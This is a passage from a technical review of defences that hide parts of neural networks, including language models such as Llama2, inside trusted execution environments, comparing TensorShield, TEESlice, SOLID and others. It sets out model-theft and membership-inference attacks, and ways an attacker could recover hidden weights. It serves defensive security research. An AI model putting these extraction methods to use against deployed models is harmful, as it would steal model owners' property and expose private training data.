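The benchmark's VGG16 figures match this layout. To block the confidence-score attack, the TEE had to hold the classifier and the last convolution for UTKFace, the last two for STL-10, the last three for CIFAR-10 and the last four for CIFAR-100. In ResNet18, the required share was 24% for every dataset, which corresponds to the last two residual blocks and the classifier. These hold about three-quarters of the network's weights, or some 34 MB. On DarkneTZ's main test board, the trusted application had 14 MiB of memory. A designer with a small TrustZone memory could therefore fit the recommended last layer but, in most of these cases, not all the layers needed to block the attack.

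### Why the required share varies

The amount of shielding needed varied widely around the averages. For AlexNet on STL-10 and UTKFace, shielding final layers that accounted for 39% of the arithmetic stopped theft, but on both CIFAR datasets the whole network had to be shielded. For ResNet18, the figure was 37% on UTKFace and 100% on the other three datasets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a designer can't predict the right amount and has to run the attacks for each model and dataset.

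Differences in query limits and network design may explain some of the variation. UTKFace has a smaller query limit than the CIFAR datasets, so an attacker has fewer examples from which to relearn the hidden layers, and the copy may fall to the baseline sooner. Networks also divide their arithmetic differently among their layers, so the share done by the same three hidden layers can vary widely from one network to another.

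Other differences probably have more to do with the method. For Magnitude and SOTER, the team tried only a few shield sizes, with none between 90% and 100% of the weights or layers, so a reported 100% may mean that slightly less would have been enough. When layers are chosen at random, the result also depends partly on luck. Against the confidence-score attack, shielding randomly chosen layers with 0.1% of VGG16's arithmetic was enough on both CIFAR-100 and UTKFace, whereas ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 needed 73%. The 0.1% shield is unlikely to have removed what VGG16 had memorised, and the benchmark's other measurements suggest that it didn't.

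### The 50% membership baseline

In the membership tests, the attacker reads confidence scores from the victim if nothing is shielded, and otherwise from the surrogate. When the whole victim is in the TEE, the surrogate starts from the public model and is trained only on the attacker's own queries, so its scores don't distinguish members from non-members. This is largely why the baseline is 50%.

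A fully shielded victim still answers queries, and its labels give some indication of which images it was trained on. The victims in these tests correctly classified 99.9–100% of their training images but fewer new images, from 48% for AlexNet on CIFAR-100 to 93% for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The gap attack exploits this difference by treating every correctly classified image as a training image. It needs no exposed weights, and it would be right about 76% of the time for AlexNet on CIFAR-100 and about 61% of the time on average over the twelve cases.

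The exposed weights matter much less when measured against the gap attack's 61%. The benchmark's attack beats the gap attack by about 9 percentage points when nothing is shielded, 6 with the early layers shielded and 3 with the final layer shielded. Against SOTER it does 3 points worse than the gap attack, so an attacker would do better to ignore the exposed layers and use only the labels. Shielding the final layer still works better than shielding the early layers, but only by about 3 points, and a better label-only attack could narrow that advantage further.

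SOTER's good membership score also looks doubtful. For VGG16 on CIFAR-100, the confidence-score attack on SOTER was 50.1% accurate, which is no better than chance. Yet the surrogate classified the victim's training images correctly 41 percentage points more often than new images. Applying the gap rule to that surrogate would identify membership with about 71% accuracy, so the attack failed to use membership information that was available. The surrogate's average confidence differed by only 6 points between members and non-members, compared with 36 points for the unshielded network, so its scores probably no longer resembled those used to train the attacker's membership classifier.

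Across the whole benchmark, too, the surrogate was on average 22 to 24 points more accurate on members than on non-members, whichever placement the team tested. The difference for the unshielded victim was 22 points. By this measure, none of the four schemes, at its default setting, removed any membership information from the copy. This is also why the shield needs 76% of the arithmetic in the last row of the table on shield sizes, compared with 17% for the confidence-score attack.

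### Private training before the split

Zhang and colleagues trace the failures to the order in which companies do things. A company fine-tunes a whole public network on its private data and only afterwards chooses which part to shield. The weights of each layer are then

$$w_{\text{victim}} = w_{\text{public}} + \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the change from fine-tuning. Because fine-tuning updates every layer, every exposed layer has a $\Delta$ that depends on the private data. An attacker who downloads the public network can find it by subtraction. However the designer draws the boundary afterwards, some of what the private data contributed is on the wrong side of it.

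This explains well why the exposed part is valuable, but an attacker must also replace the hidden part. They can often relearn a hidden last layer from a few hundred labels, or use public early layers unchanged. A hidden part that was hard to replace could in principle protect a model even if every exposed layer had changed. The diagnosis therefore proves only that these four ways of choosing the split failed, not that splitting after training must fail.

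The alternative is to fix the exposed layers at their public values before training, so that $\Delta$ is zero in every layer the attacker can see. The simplest version, used by an earlier system called eNNclave, trains only the last part of the network. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, eNNclave lowered accuracy by 34% on average.

Their own remedy, TEESlice, leaves a public network unchanged on the GPU and adds small private layers, or slices, that take the output of one public layer and feed a later one. Each slice is about 18 times smaller than the public layer it feeds. The company trains the slices on its private data. It then repeatedly removes the least important ones and retrains, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original network's. The TEE holds the remaining slices and the non-linear steps, and masks every activation it sends to the GPU with fresh random numbers, as Slalom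 does. On average, 5% of the arithmetic ran in the TEE. Stolen copies were 1.23 times as accurate as the baseline, and the benchmark's membership attack did no better than chance, although the victim's labels can still reveal members. Excluding AlexNet, which TEESlice replaced with a stronger network, accuracy fell by 0.34%. On a desktop computer, the system classified 41–86 images per second, compared with 2–8 for networks entirely inside SGX and 103–495 on the GPU alone. The conference's reviewers worried that a busy device might use up its random masks, each of which requires a computation in advance. The researchers replied that the device could download more from the model's provider.

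### Larger networks and other victims

The ranking of the four schemes against theft changes with the set of networks tested. In the original 12 cases, SOTER did best and Serdab worst. Li and colleagues' extended version adds two larger networks, ResNet34 and VGG19, for a total of 20 cases. Across all 20, Magnitude does best, at 3.85 times the baseline, followed by Serdab at 4.10, SOTER at 4.20 and DarkneTZ at 4.27.

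Much of this change comes from one case. For ResNet34 on CIFAR-10, the stolen copy was 14% accurate against Magnitude and 31% against Serdab, compared with 86% against DarkneTZ and 93% against SOTER. For the smaller ResNet18, also on CIFAR-10, the copies were 90% accurate against Magnitude and 94% against Serdab. The most likely explanation for the two low ResNet34 results is that the copies failed to train properly, and an attacker who noticed could try again with different settings. Without this case, all four averages lie between about 4.0 and 4.2. Li and colleagues report one figure for each case and no range over repeated runs, so differences this small don't support a ranking.

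The membership results changed less, with the multiples staying within 0.02 of the original ones. Blocking the confidence-score attack required 21% of the arithmetic for the final layers, compared with 46–71% for the other placements.

The choice of victim models probably favours the attacker. Each was fine-tuned from a known public model, and three of the four datasets show everyday objects, much like the ImageNet photographs on which public image classifiers are usually trained. The public model's layers should therefore be unusually good substitutes for the shielded ones. The benchmark doesn't include a network fine-tuned for chest X-rays, whose later layers would change much more, or one trained from scratch, for which the attacker would have no public original to copy.

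The comparison also doesn't show how the four older placements fare with more queries. The researchers varied the number from 50 to 30,000, but compared only TEESlice with full shielding, and found no significant difference between them. They also tested TEESlice, but not the four older placements, on BART, a language model. Stolen copies of BART averaged 56% accuracy with full shielding and 81% with none.

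Later work, including Wang and colleagues' attack on SOTER, supports the general finding for some of these schemes. *TensorShield* also reruns the benchmark's baselines.

Serdab was designed to hide a homeowner's video from a computing provider, not to prevent theft of the classifier, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well it does its job. Zhang and colleagues excluded Slalom, which also protects the user's input, because it can't prevent model theft, and the same reasoning would have excluded Serdab. They tested no attacks that reconstruct an input, so the poor scores for early-layer shielding show only that it is a bad way to protect a model or its training set.

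## Choosing what to shield by how hard it is to relearn

In the benchmark, fixed rules such as always shielding the final layers, or always the first few, left stolen copies about four times as accurate as the black-box baseline. The amount of shielding needed to stop theft also varied a lot from model to model. The alternative is to score each part of a particular model and shield the parts that score highest. TensorShield does this, and reports protection close to that of full shielding while hiding about 8% of the weights in one of its test networks. But its designers used the same kind of attack to choose the shield and to test it, so the result is weak evidence of protection against a different attacker.

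### Scores that leave out the attacker

Some scores express a fixed rule as a number. *SelTZ* gives a layer at distance $d$ from the output of a network of depth $D$ the score $1 - d/D$, which favours the final layers in every network. One of its methods then selects the weights with the largest absolute values within the chosen layers. According to the paper, Shapley values, which average a weight's effect over all possible combinations of the other weights, would be a better measure but take too long to compute. Zuo and colleagues also rank by weight size when choosing which rows of weights to encrypt.

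Neither score accounts for whether an attacker could find the hidden weights in the public ancestor or relearn them from a few hundred labels.

### The ElasticTrainer score

TensorShield starts from a score designed for a different purpose. Huang, Yang and Gao (2023), in *ElasticTrainer*, wanted to speed up training on small devices. Training a ResNet50 on 5,994 photographs can take more than 30 days on a Raspberry Pi 4, so their system trains only the tensors that currently matter most. A tensor here is one block of weights, such as all the filters in a convolution, and a layer can contain several. The score for tensor $k$ is

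$$I_k = \sum_i \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i^k}\,\Delta w_i^k$$

where $\Delta w_i^k$ is the latest change to the tensor's $i$-th weight. If a weight's gradient is 2 and training has just moved the weight by −0.1, the loss should have fallen by about 0.2. Adding up these products estimates how much the whole tensor's update lowered the loss. The sum is negative when the loss falls, so the example below uses its size.

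TensorShield computes its score for a specific epoch (one pass through the data), so its ranking could change with the epoch chosen. When Huang and colleagues searched for the best set of tensors to train in a ResNet50, the set that worked best for the first two epochs soon stopped being the best.

### TensorShield's two corrections

The designers of *TensorShield* object that ElasticTrainer's score overrates two kinds of tensor: large ones that an attacker can easily retrain, and ones that an attacker can take from the public ancestor. Their criticality score has a correction for each:

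$$C_k = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i^k}\,\Delta w_i^k\right) \times \left(1 - \cos\!\left(f(V_k),\, f(P_k)\right)\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of weights in the tensor, and $V_k$ and $P_k$ are the versions of the tensor in the victim and the public ancestor, respectively. The function $f$ is Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced the network's decision.

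The first factor is ElasticTrainer's score divided by the number of weights, so a tensor no longer scores highly just for being large. The researchers justify this with a theoretical result that wide networks make nearly the same decisions each time they are trained, which suggests that an attacker could reproduce what a large tensor does. But an attacker with only a few hundred labels might find a large tensor harder to retrain than a small one.

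The second factor, which the researchers call attention transition, compares the two heat maps by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they highlight the same regions in the same proportions and 0 if they share no region. A tensor that contributes a lot to the task therefore gets a low score if the corresponding public tensor already focuses on the same parts of the image.

A small example shows how the corrections can reverse a ranking. Suppose that training moves each weight by −0.1 times its gradient.

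| | Tensor A | Tensor B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 10 | 2 |
| Gradient of each weight | 1 | 2 |
| Latest change to each weight | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| ElasticTrainer score (total fall in loss) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Average fall in loss per weight | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Cosine similarity to the ancestor's heat map | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| One minus the similarity | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| TensorShield score | 0.01 | 0.20 |

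ElasticTrainer ranks A first. TensorShield gives B a score 20 times higher, and shielding B takes a fifth of the memory.

Heat maps show which parts of an image a network relies on, but that is only part of what it has learned. If a company fine-tunes a public animal classifier to recognise a rare disease in dogs' eyes, both networks may rely on the eyes but classify them differently. The tensors responsible for that difference could then get a low score even though they hold the company's private knowledge.

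### Choosing how many tensors to shield

A ResNet50 has 214 tensors and therefore $2^{214}$ possible selections of tensors to shield. Because the score ranks the tensors, the designer only has to choose $k$, the number to shield from the top of the ranking.

For each candidate $k$, TensorShield simulates a theft with the surrogate attack, using a set of validation images less than 1% the size of the training set. The shield is large enough when the surrogate is at most one percentage point more accurate than it would be against a fully shielded victim.

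Training a surrogate usually takes about 100 epochs, which is slow if the designer has to do it for every $k$, but the first few epochs already indicate how the attack will end. In a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, shielding the top three or five tensors gave the surrogate a much lower initial loss than full shielding did, presumably because the exposed tensors could already do much of the task. With seven tensors shielded, the loss still fell more slowly than under full shielding, but with nine or ten it fell at almost the same rate, so nine were enough.

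TensorShield compares the surrogate's starting loss, and how quickly that loss falls early in training, with the same measures under full shielding. Once a value of $k$ passes, it reduces the protected share of each selected layer while the surrogate stays within the target. Each evaluation needed at most 20 epochs and 10.9 on average, which cut evaluation time by 89.1%.

However, an early loss curve can be misleading. In Ren and colleagues' digit network, protecting more filters made the exposed part less accurate at first but more accurate after retraining. An attacker whose copy improves slowly could also train it for longer.

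### Masking the activations that reveal members

Masking every activation that leaves the TEE, as Slalom does, adds a lot of overhead on a phone. *TensorShield* cites overheads of 150–160% for ShadowNet on the HiKey 960 board, caused by refreshing the masks.

TensorShield saves time by masking only the activations that would help with membership inference. For each one, it compares how the network's internal values, such as gradients, are distributed for members ($p$) and non-members ($q$), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

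$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D(p\,\Vert\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(q\,\Vert\,m), \qquad m = \frac{p+q}{2}$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that YerbaBuena used to choose its cut. Swapping members and non-members changes $D$ but not the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

TensorShield masks activations in order of divergence until a simulated membership attack is at most one percentage point more accurate than under full shielding. To save time, it first discards activations with a divergence below 0.1, which the researchers found usually made no difference to the attack.

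That threshold offers no guarantee by itself. Suppose a unit is active for 68% of members and 32% of non-members. The divergence is about 0.096, so TensorShield would leave the unit unmasked. But an attacker who guesses "member" when the unit is active and "non-member" otherwise would be right 68% of the time. An attacker might also be able to combine many smaller differences.

### Running critical tensors in disguise

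TensorShield keeps some critical tensors outside the TEE, transforming their weights to hide the true values and correcting the results inside the TEE. For each critical tensor, it measures how long the computation would take this way in ordinary memory and how long it would take on the secure processor, then picks the faster option that fits in secure memory.

For ResNet18 on the small CIFAR-100 images, all the critical tensors ran in the TEE. On the larger STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet images, they ran faster on the GPU in disguised form. Protection on these two datasets therefore depends partly on the disguise, and attackers have broken several similar ones, including ShadowNet and ArrowCloak. TensorShield selects the critical tensors before deciding where to run them, so its simulated attack doesn't include trying to remove the disguise.

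### What the evaluation found

The researchers tested ResNet18, ResNet50, MobileNetV2 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Averaged over these cases, theft was 1.03 times as successful against TensorShield as against full shielding, and membership inference was 1.00 times as successful.

In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, TensorShield used its score to select about 8% of the weights for protection, in tensors near both the input and the output. Shielding the last four layers covered over 85% of the weights and still failed to stop model theft. At four bytes per weight, 8% of the network's 11.2 million weights takes up about 3.6 MB, which would fit in the 14 MiB available to DarkneTZ's trusted application. The TensorShield researchers nevertheless enlarged the secure memory to 64 MB on the HiKey 960 and 32 MB on a Raspberry Pi, which most app developers can't do.

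To see how much the new score contributed, they also ranked tensors by two older measures and shielded the highest-ranked ones first, until theft fell to the same target.

| Score used for ranking | Reduction in protected weights with TensorShield | Difference as a share of the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 87.82% | 50.60 percentage points |
| ElasticTrainer | 70.32% | 17.62 percentage points |

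Comparisons with ElasticTrainer and integrated gradients suggest that TensorShield protected about 7% of the weights on average, while those methods protected roughly 25% and 58%, respectively. In ResNet18, TensorShield left out five tensors that ElasticTrainer selected, three because they behaved much like their public counterparts and two because of their size. The savings were greatest on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which the researchers attribute to the public models already containing more of what these simpler, ten-class tasks need.

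All three scores reached the same level of protection against theft because the team kept adding tensors until the simulated attack failed. The level of security therefore depends on the simulated attack, and the score only affects how much of the network must be shielded to reach it. A random ranking with the same stopping rule would have been a useful comparison, because it would show whether the score finds especially important tensors or whether much of the protection comes simply from shielding tensors in many parts of the network.

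Hiding the final classifier was often enough to defend the simpler networks against membership inference, but the more complex ones also leaked membership through earlier tensors. On STL-10, TensorShield's advantage over shielding one end of the network was smallest for MobileNetV2, larger for the two ResNets, and largest for VGG16.

On the HiKey 960, TensorShield was on average 4.32 times as fast as Occlumency, which runs the whole network in the TEE. It was 5.85 times as fast as GroupCover, which disguises all the linear layers. For ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, it took 0.863 seconds per image, compared with 3.821 for Occlumency. The advantage was smaller on the Raspberry Pi, where TensorShield was 2.11 times as fast as Occlumency and 1.74 times as fast as GroupCover.

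### Choosing and testing with one attack

TensorShield chooses which tensors to shield by simulating Knockoff Nets, an attack that trains a copy on the victim's answers. Its evaluation uses a surrogate attack with Knockoff Nets' settings. For membership inference, both selection and evaluation use attack code from the ML-Doctor toolkit. The 1.03× result is therefore close to what the stopping rule guarantees. If a fully shielded victim allows a copy that is 33% accurate, the rule permits one that is 34% accurate, which is a ratio of 1.03.

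The final attack ran for longer, so this confirms that the shortcut based on early loss curves works, but it doesn't show that a different attack would fail. Suppose one shield covers 20% of the weights and limits attacks A and B to 16% accuracy, while another covers 8% and limits A to 16% but B only to 50%. A designer who tests only A will choose the second shield because it is smaller. Searching for the smallest shield that defeats one attack can therefore favour shields that depend on that attack's weaknesses.

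Instead of relearning the shielded weights, an attacker could solve for them using the activations. In the CIFAR-100 test, TensorShield ran the ResNet18's critical tensors in the TEE without masking any activations. One high-scoring tensor is the first convolution in the network's third stage. In the usual ResNet18 for images of this size, each filter in that layer has 1,152 weights and produces 64 outputs per image. If the layers on either side are exposed, an attacker could solve for the weights from about 19 images, or 37 if ReLU turns half the outputs into zeros. Both numbers are far below the 500 queries that TensorShield's threat model allows for CIFAR-100.

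The attack would be harder if several neighbouring tensors were inside the TEE. TensorShield could also mask everything that enters or leaves a shielded tensor, but that would make it slower. It currently chooses which activations to mask by how much they reveal about membership, which has little to do with how much they reveal about hidden weights.

More queries would also raise the black-box baseline, so the ratio could rise or fall, and a designer would need to rerun the selection to find out which.

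Nobody seems to have published an attack aimed at TensorShield. Saini and colleagues cite TensorShield, but their attack targets systems that reuse precomputed noise. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on mobile devices, repeats the claim that TensorShield gives near-full protection and lists the time needed for profiling and selection as its drawback.

A better test would choose the shield using one attack and then try other attacks on it. Min and colleagues partly did this with TT-SEAL, which encrypts selected blocks of a compressed network. They chose how much to encrypt by training a surrogate and requiring its accuracy to stay within three percentage points of the black-box baseline. They then used seven other methods to design images to fool the victim, and all seven did about as badly as against a fully encrypted network. But every method used the same kind of surrogate,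 with random numbers in place of the encrypted weights. A thief who replaced those weights differently could start from a better surrogate.

### Whether a finished model can be split safely

TensorShield's result conflicts less than it appears to with the argument that no partial shield can protect a model after private training. Li and colleagues conclude that the amount of shielding a network needs is hard to predict without running the attacks. TensorShield's designers found the same irregular pattern when they shielded layers starting from either end of the network, and their system runs a simulated attack for each model.

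The benchmark also only enlarged the shields of existing schemes, so it could have missed a small group of tensors at different depths that would stop the surrogate attack. TensorShield's results suggest such groups exist.

The two teams' figures are not directly comparable because they trained different victim models. TensorShield's ResNet18 classified 60.72% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly, while the benchmark's stolen copy of an unshielded ResNet18 reached 81.6%. An attacker gains less from stealing a less accurate model, which could make it easier to reduce theft to the baseline.

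The argument against splitting a finished model is stronger for membership attacks, because the exposed tensors may retain traces of training examples even if they are useless for classifying new images. TensorShield reports that its simulated membership attack did no better than against full shielding. It doesn't report whether its surrogates were more accurate on members than on non-members, the measure that revealed hidden leakage in the benchmark.

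TensorShield works on a model that is already trained, so it is useful to companies that can't retrain, whereas TEESlice has to be adopted before training. The TensorShield paper tests only image classifiers and leaves language models to future work.

### Other systems that select layers

Among the partitioning systems that Tsiatsikas and colleagues review, *SecureQNN* (Costa, Gomes and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to directly measuring how hard layers are to relearn. It is designed for microcontrollers running networks with low-precision weights. It reveals layers to a simulated attacker one at a time, starting from the output, and counts the epochs the attacker needs to match the victim's accuracy. If access to a set of layers would let the attacker succeed with less training than the owner needed from scratch, it places those layers in the TEE.

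An epoch is an awkward unit for this comparison because its length depends on the size of the dataset. An attacker who trains for 100 epochs on 500 images processes as many images as an owner who trains for one epoch on 50,000. SecureQNN could therefore rate a theft as difficult even when it is quick and requires little data. The simulated attacker also keeps the exposed layers frozen, the restriction that weakened the attack on SEAL. Costa and colleagues describe a plan and measure the memory and time needed to run whole networks in the TEE, but they don't yet report which layers the method selects or how well the partly shielded network resists theft.

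The review also lists *LEAP* (2021) as a partitioning method, although LEAP doesn't score layers. It gives mobile apps isolated environments with access to hardware such as the GPU, and can protect an entire model.

The selectors differ in what they measure and in how they decide when to stop.

| System | What it scores | What determines the size of the shield |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Total absolute size of each row of weights | A fixed share, chosen after attack tests |
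| SelTZ | A layer's distance from the output, then the size of its weights | Available secure memory |
| TT-SEAL | Sensitivity of the loss and output to each block | Surrogate within 3 percentage points of the baseline |
| SecureQNN | Epochs an attacker needs to rebuild the model | Attacker's epochs at least equal to the owner's |
| TensorShield | Average contribution to lower loss, times the change in attention | Surrogate within 1 percentage point of the baseline |

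## Which end of a language model to shield

The TensorShield experiments covered only image classifiers. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of placements for language models. Hiding one or two layers at the input end prevented copying about as well as hiding the whole model, whereas hiding the last layer hardly helped. However, the attacker in these tests filled the missing layers with random numbers. If the model were fine-tuned, an attacker could instead copy those layers from the public model it was fine-tuned from, and the advantage of hiding the early layers would probably disappear.

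The SOLID method first appeared as EX-Priv in *Enhancing the Resilience of LLMs Against Grey-box Extractions* (2024), then as SCARA in *Archilles’ Heel in Semi-open LLMs* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024). All three versions report the same main result, so they count as one piece of evidence.

### How the SOLID team tested placements

SOLID is meant for companies that install a language model on a customer's machines. The customer wants to adapt the model by retraining the exposed layers, and the company wants to stop anyone from copying it. SOLID hides decoder layers, the repeating blocks of a language model. Each layer has an attention step, in which tokens draw information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately.

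Huang and colleagues used five models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters: Phi-1.5, Phi-2, Mistral-7B, and the chat versions of Llama2-7B and Llama2-70B. The attacker queries the victim to build a set of 51,000 examples, half based on practice questions for MMLU and half on general instructions from a dataset called Alpaca. They copy the exposed layers, put random numbers in the hidden ones, and train the result in one of three ways:

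- They train all the weights, exposed and hidden.
- They freeze the exposed layers and train only the replacements.
- They record the activations that leave the shielded part and train a replacement to reproduce them.

The researchers ran each copy on sixteen benchmarks of reasoning, reading, knowledge, coding, mathematics and general ability. They divided the copy's score by the original model's to get a recovery ratio. If $I$ is the set of hidden layers, $R(I)$ is the ratio the attacker achieves, and the designer wants the smallest $I$ for which

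$$R(I) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,R(\text{all layers})$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance.

### What the attackers recovered

The next table gives average recovery ratios when the attacker trained all the weights. DarkneTZ here means hiding the last decoder layer. SAP-DP exposes the first six layers, hides the others and adds noise to the logits.

| Model | Layers SOLID hides | SOLID | DarkneTZ | SAP-DP | Whole model hidden |
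|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | First 2 of 80 | 21.9% | 77.9% | 21.8% | 22.8% |
| Llama2-7B | First 1 of 32 | 25.3% | 86.5% | 24.4% | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | First 1 of 32 | 22.5% | 73.7% | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Phi-2 | First 2 of 32 | 23.9% | 88.9% | 22.3% | 22.4% |

SOLID hides two layers in Llama2-70B and DarkneTZ only one, so the team also compared equal numbers of layers.

| Llama2-70B | Original model | First two layers hidden | Last two layers hidden | Whole model hidden |
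|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday reasoning, two choices) | 80.7% | 50.5% | 79.1% | 50.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge, four choices) | 63.1% | 23.2% | 63.6% | 23.0% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 73.5% | 0.0% | 52.7% | 0.0% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 25.0% | 0.0% | 13.4% | 0.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 53.2% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 0.0% |
| Average recovery ratio | – | 21.73% | 74.94% | 22.55% |

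With the first two layers hidden, the attacker's copy does about as well as guessing on multiple-choice questions and scores zero on questions that need a written answer, so a recovery ratio of about 22% does not mean that the attacker got a fifth of the model's ability. With the last two layers hidden, the copy matches the original on MMLU and solves about half as many mathematics problems.

More attack data barely helped against SOLID. Increasing the attack set for Llama2-7B from 51,000 to 500,000 examples raised the recovery ratio from 25.3% to 25.8%. With the last layer hidden instead, the same increase raised the ratio from 86.5% to 96.9%.

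The other two training methods gave similar results on Llama2-70B. With SOLID, the recovery ratio was 22.6% when the attacker trained only the replacement layers and 22.4% when they fitted the recorded activations. With the last layer hidden, the figures were 78.1% and 77.4%.

The failure of the activation attack on SOLID is surprising because the attacker chooses the prompts and can read everything that leaves the shielded layers. A decoder layer in Llama2-7B has about 200 million weights, and its output for each token is a list of 4,096 numbers. If the attacker used 51,000 examples averaging 100 tokens, they would have about 100 output numbers for every hidden weight. Many would be redundant, but lack of information is unlikely to be the main problem. More likely, training from random weights didn't find a good solution, and a better method might. The attack in *Cryptanalytic Extraction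 on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* needs roughly the access that SOLID gives an attacker when it hides only the first layer.

The fully shielded baseline is also unrealistically low. The attacker trains a model of the same size from random weights on 51,000 examples, which is far too few to teach it language. A real attacker would fine-tune another public language model on the victim's answers and do much better. The comparison still shows that the layers SOLID exposes gave this attacker almost no help, but it doesn't show that full shielding would limit a competent attacker to 22%.

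### Moving the hidden layer through the model

The researchers moved a shield of fixed size through each model to find where protection ends. The shield covered one layer in the 7-billion-parameter models and two in the Phi models. The figures below are the copy's average score divided by the original's, so they differ slightly from the earlier averages.

| Position of the hidden layers | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-2 | Phi-1.5 |
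|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the input | 30.8% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 35.0% |
| Halfway | 36.9% | 28.8% | 72.5% | 76.8% |
| Three-quarters of the way | 68.9% | 42.1% | 77.2% | 84.3% |
| At or next to the output | 86.2% | 64.1% | 87.9% | 89.6% |
| Whole model hidden | 31.4% | 26.1% | 25.6% | 33.8% |

In every model, the attacker's copy was much better when the hidden layers were near the output. Huang and colleagues call the point where protection began to fail the transition layer. Its position varied a lot, from the 14th layer in Llama2-7B to the 24th in Mistral-7B. In the Phi models, only hiding the first pair of layers gave good protection. Hiding the second pair instead let the attacker recover 55.9% in both models.

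In OPT-350M, a much smaller model, hiding a few layers didn't work. The attacker recovered 81–91%, depending on which layers were hidden, compared with 61% when the whole model was hidden. The middle layers were the best ones to hide.

The team also varied how much of Llama2-7B's first layer they hid. Hiding the attention step's four weight matrices, 1% of the model, left a recovery ratio of 56.3%. Hiding the entire layer, 3% of the model, reduced it to 29.5%. Mistral-7B needed only about 100 million hidden weights.

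These layers are a small share of the model, but they need a lot of secure memory. At two bytes per weight, one layer of Llama2-7B takes about 400 MB, and two layers of Llama2-70B take about 3.4 GB, far more than DarkneTZ's test board could hold. SOLID therefore needs a server TEE or a device that can enlarge its secure memory while running.

Hiding a single early layer had little effect on customisation. After fine-tuning on mathematics, Llama2-7B scored 29.0% on GSM8K with its first layer hidden and 29.3% with nothing hidden. With the first five layers hidden, it scored 21.8%.

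### The transition-layer theorem

Huang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why early layers protect better. It describes a simplified language model with $L$ layers, in which $X$ is a matrix with one row for each of $n$ tokens. Each layer computes

$$\varphi_i(X) = X + \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XQ_i(XK_i)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_Q}\,\lVert X\rVert^{2}}\right)X$$

The weight matrices $Q_i$ and $K_i$, each with $d_Q$ columns, determine how strongly each token attends to the others. The softmax turns these strengths into positive shares that add up to 1, so each layer adds a weighted average of all the tokens to every token.

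Suppose the attacker has replaced the layer at position $\alpha L$, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. All the other layers are exact copies. The theorem gives a threshold

$$\alpha^{*} = \log_2\frac{2}{1+\beta_D}$$

where $\beta_D$, a number between 0 and 1, is the largest share of a difference between tokens that can survive the averaging when no weight matrix has a norm above $D$. If $\hat f(X)[p]$ is column $p$ of the copy's output and $\mathbf{1}_n$ is a column of $n$ ones, then for $\alpha < \alpha^{*}$

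$$\lim_{L\to\infty}\left\lVert \frac{\hat f(X)[p]}{\lVert \hat f(X)[p]\rVert_2} - \frac{\mathbf{1}_n}{\sqrt{n}}\right\rVert_2 = 0$$

This holds for all replacement weights except a set of measure zero. Every token ends up with the same list of numbers, so the output matrix has rank one (its rows are all multiples of a single row) and the copy can no longer distinguish one word from another. By the theorem, for $\alpha > \alpha^{*}$ there are models in which this doesn't happen, whatever weights the attacker puts in the hidden layer.

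The proof compares how fast two parts of the signal grow. Take two tokens with the values 3 and 1. Their shared part is 2, and they differ from it by +1 and −1. Averaging leaves the shared part unchanged, so adding the average doubles it in each layer. Averaging shrinks the difference, so adding the average multiplies it by at most $1+\beta_D$. If $\beta_D$ is 0.5, ten layers turn the shared part into 2,048 and the difference into at most 58. At that maximum, the tokens are about 2,106 and 1,990, which are 6% apart. The researchers' intuition is that an error near the input passes through more of these layers and so is more likely to collapse the output. With $\beta_D = 0.5$, the threshold is about 41% of the way through the model.

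The theorem relies on several assumptions that real models don't meet:

- The model is infinitely deep.
- Each layer has only a simplified attention step and no feed-forward step, although the feed-forward step holds most of a layer's weights in models like Llama 2.
- The designer hides exactly one layer.
- The attacker leaves the exposed layers unchanged, whereas the main attack retrains them.

A more serious problem is that the proof never uses the fact that the replacement layer is wrong. Its bounds on the growth of the shared part and the differences hold for any weights of the permitted size, including the original ones, so the victim's own output would collapse too unless the original weights are in the exceptional set. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the copy fails when the original works.

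The experiments also fit the theorem poorly. The only weights in the theorem are the $Q$ and $K$ matrices, but when the team hid just those two matrices in the first layer of Llama2-7B, the attacker recovered 85.6%. The number of layers can't explain where the transition layer falls either, because Llama2-7B and Phi-2 both have 32 layers but very different transition layers. The evidence that shielding early layers works better is much stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

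A simpler explanation may be that the exposed layers after a hidden one only work on activations similar to those they were trained on. A random first layer gives all the later layers meaningless input, so the attacker's training gets little useful guidance, whereas the layers before a random last layer still produce useful features. This explanation fits Lee and colleagues' noise tests on a ResNet-26, in which damage to the first block was harder to repair than damage to the last layer.

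### Choosing the number of layers by the starting loss

SOLID still has to choose how many early layers to hide, and simulating a full attack for each option would be slow. Huang and colleagues use a score called distillation difficulty, which requires no training:

$$DD(I) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(f(X;\theta_0(I)),\,Y\big)\right]$$

Here $\theta_0(I)$ is the model with random weights in the hidden layers $I$ and the original weights everywhere else, and $\ell$ is the loss on an input $X$ with correct answer $Y$. The expectation is an average over random weights and examples, of which the team used about 1,500. SOLID starts with the first layer, adds the next ones in order, and stops when the score is within a chosen tolerance of the score for a fully hidden model.

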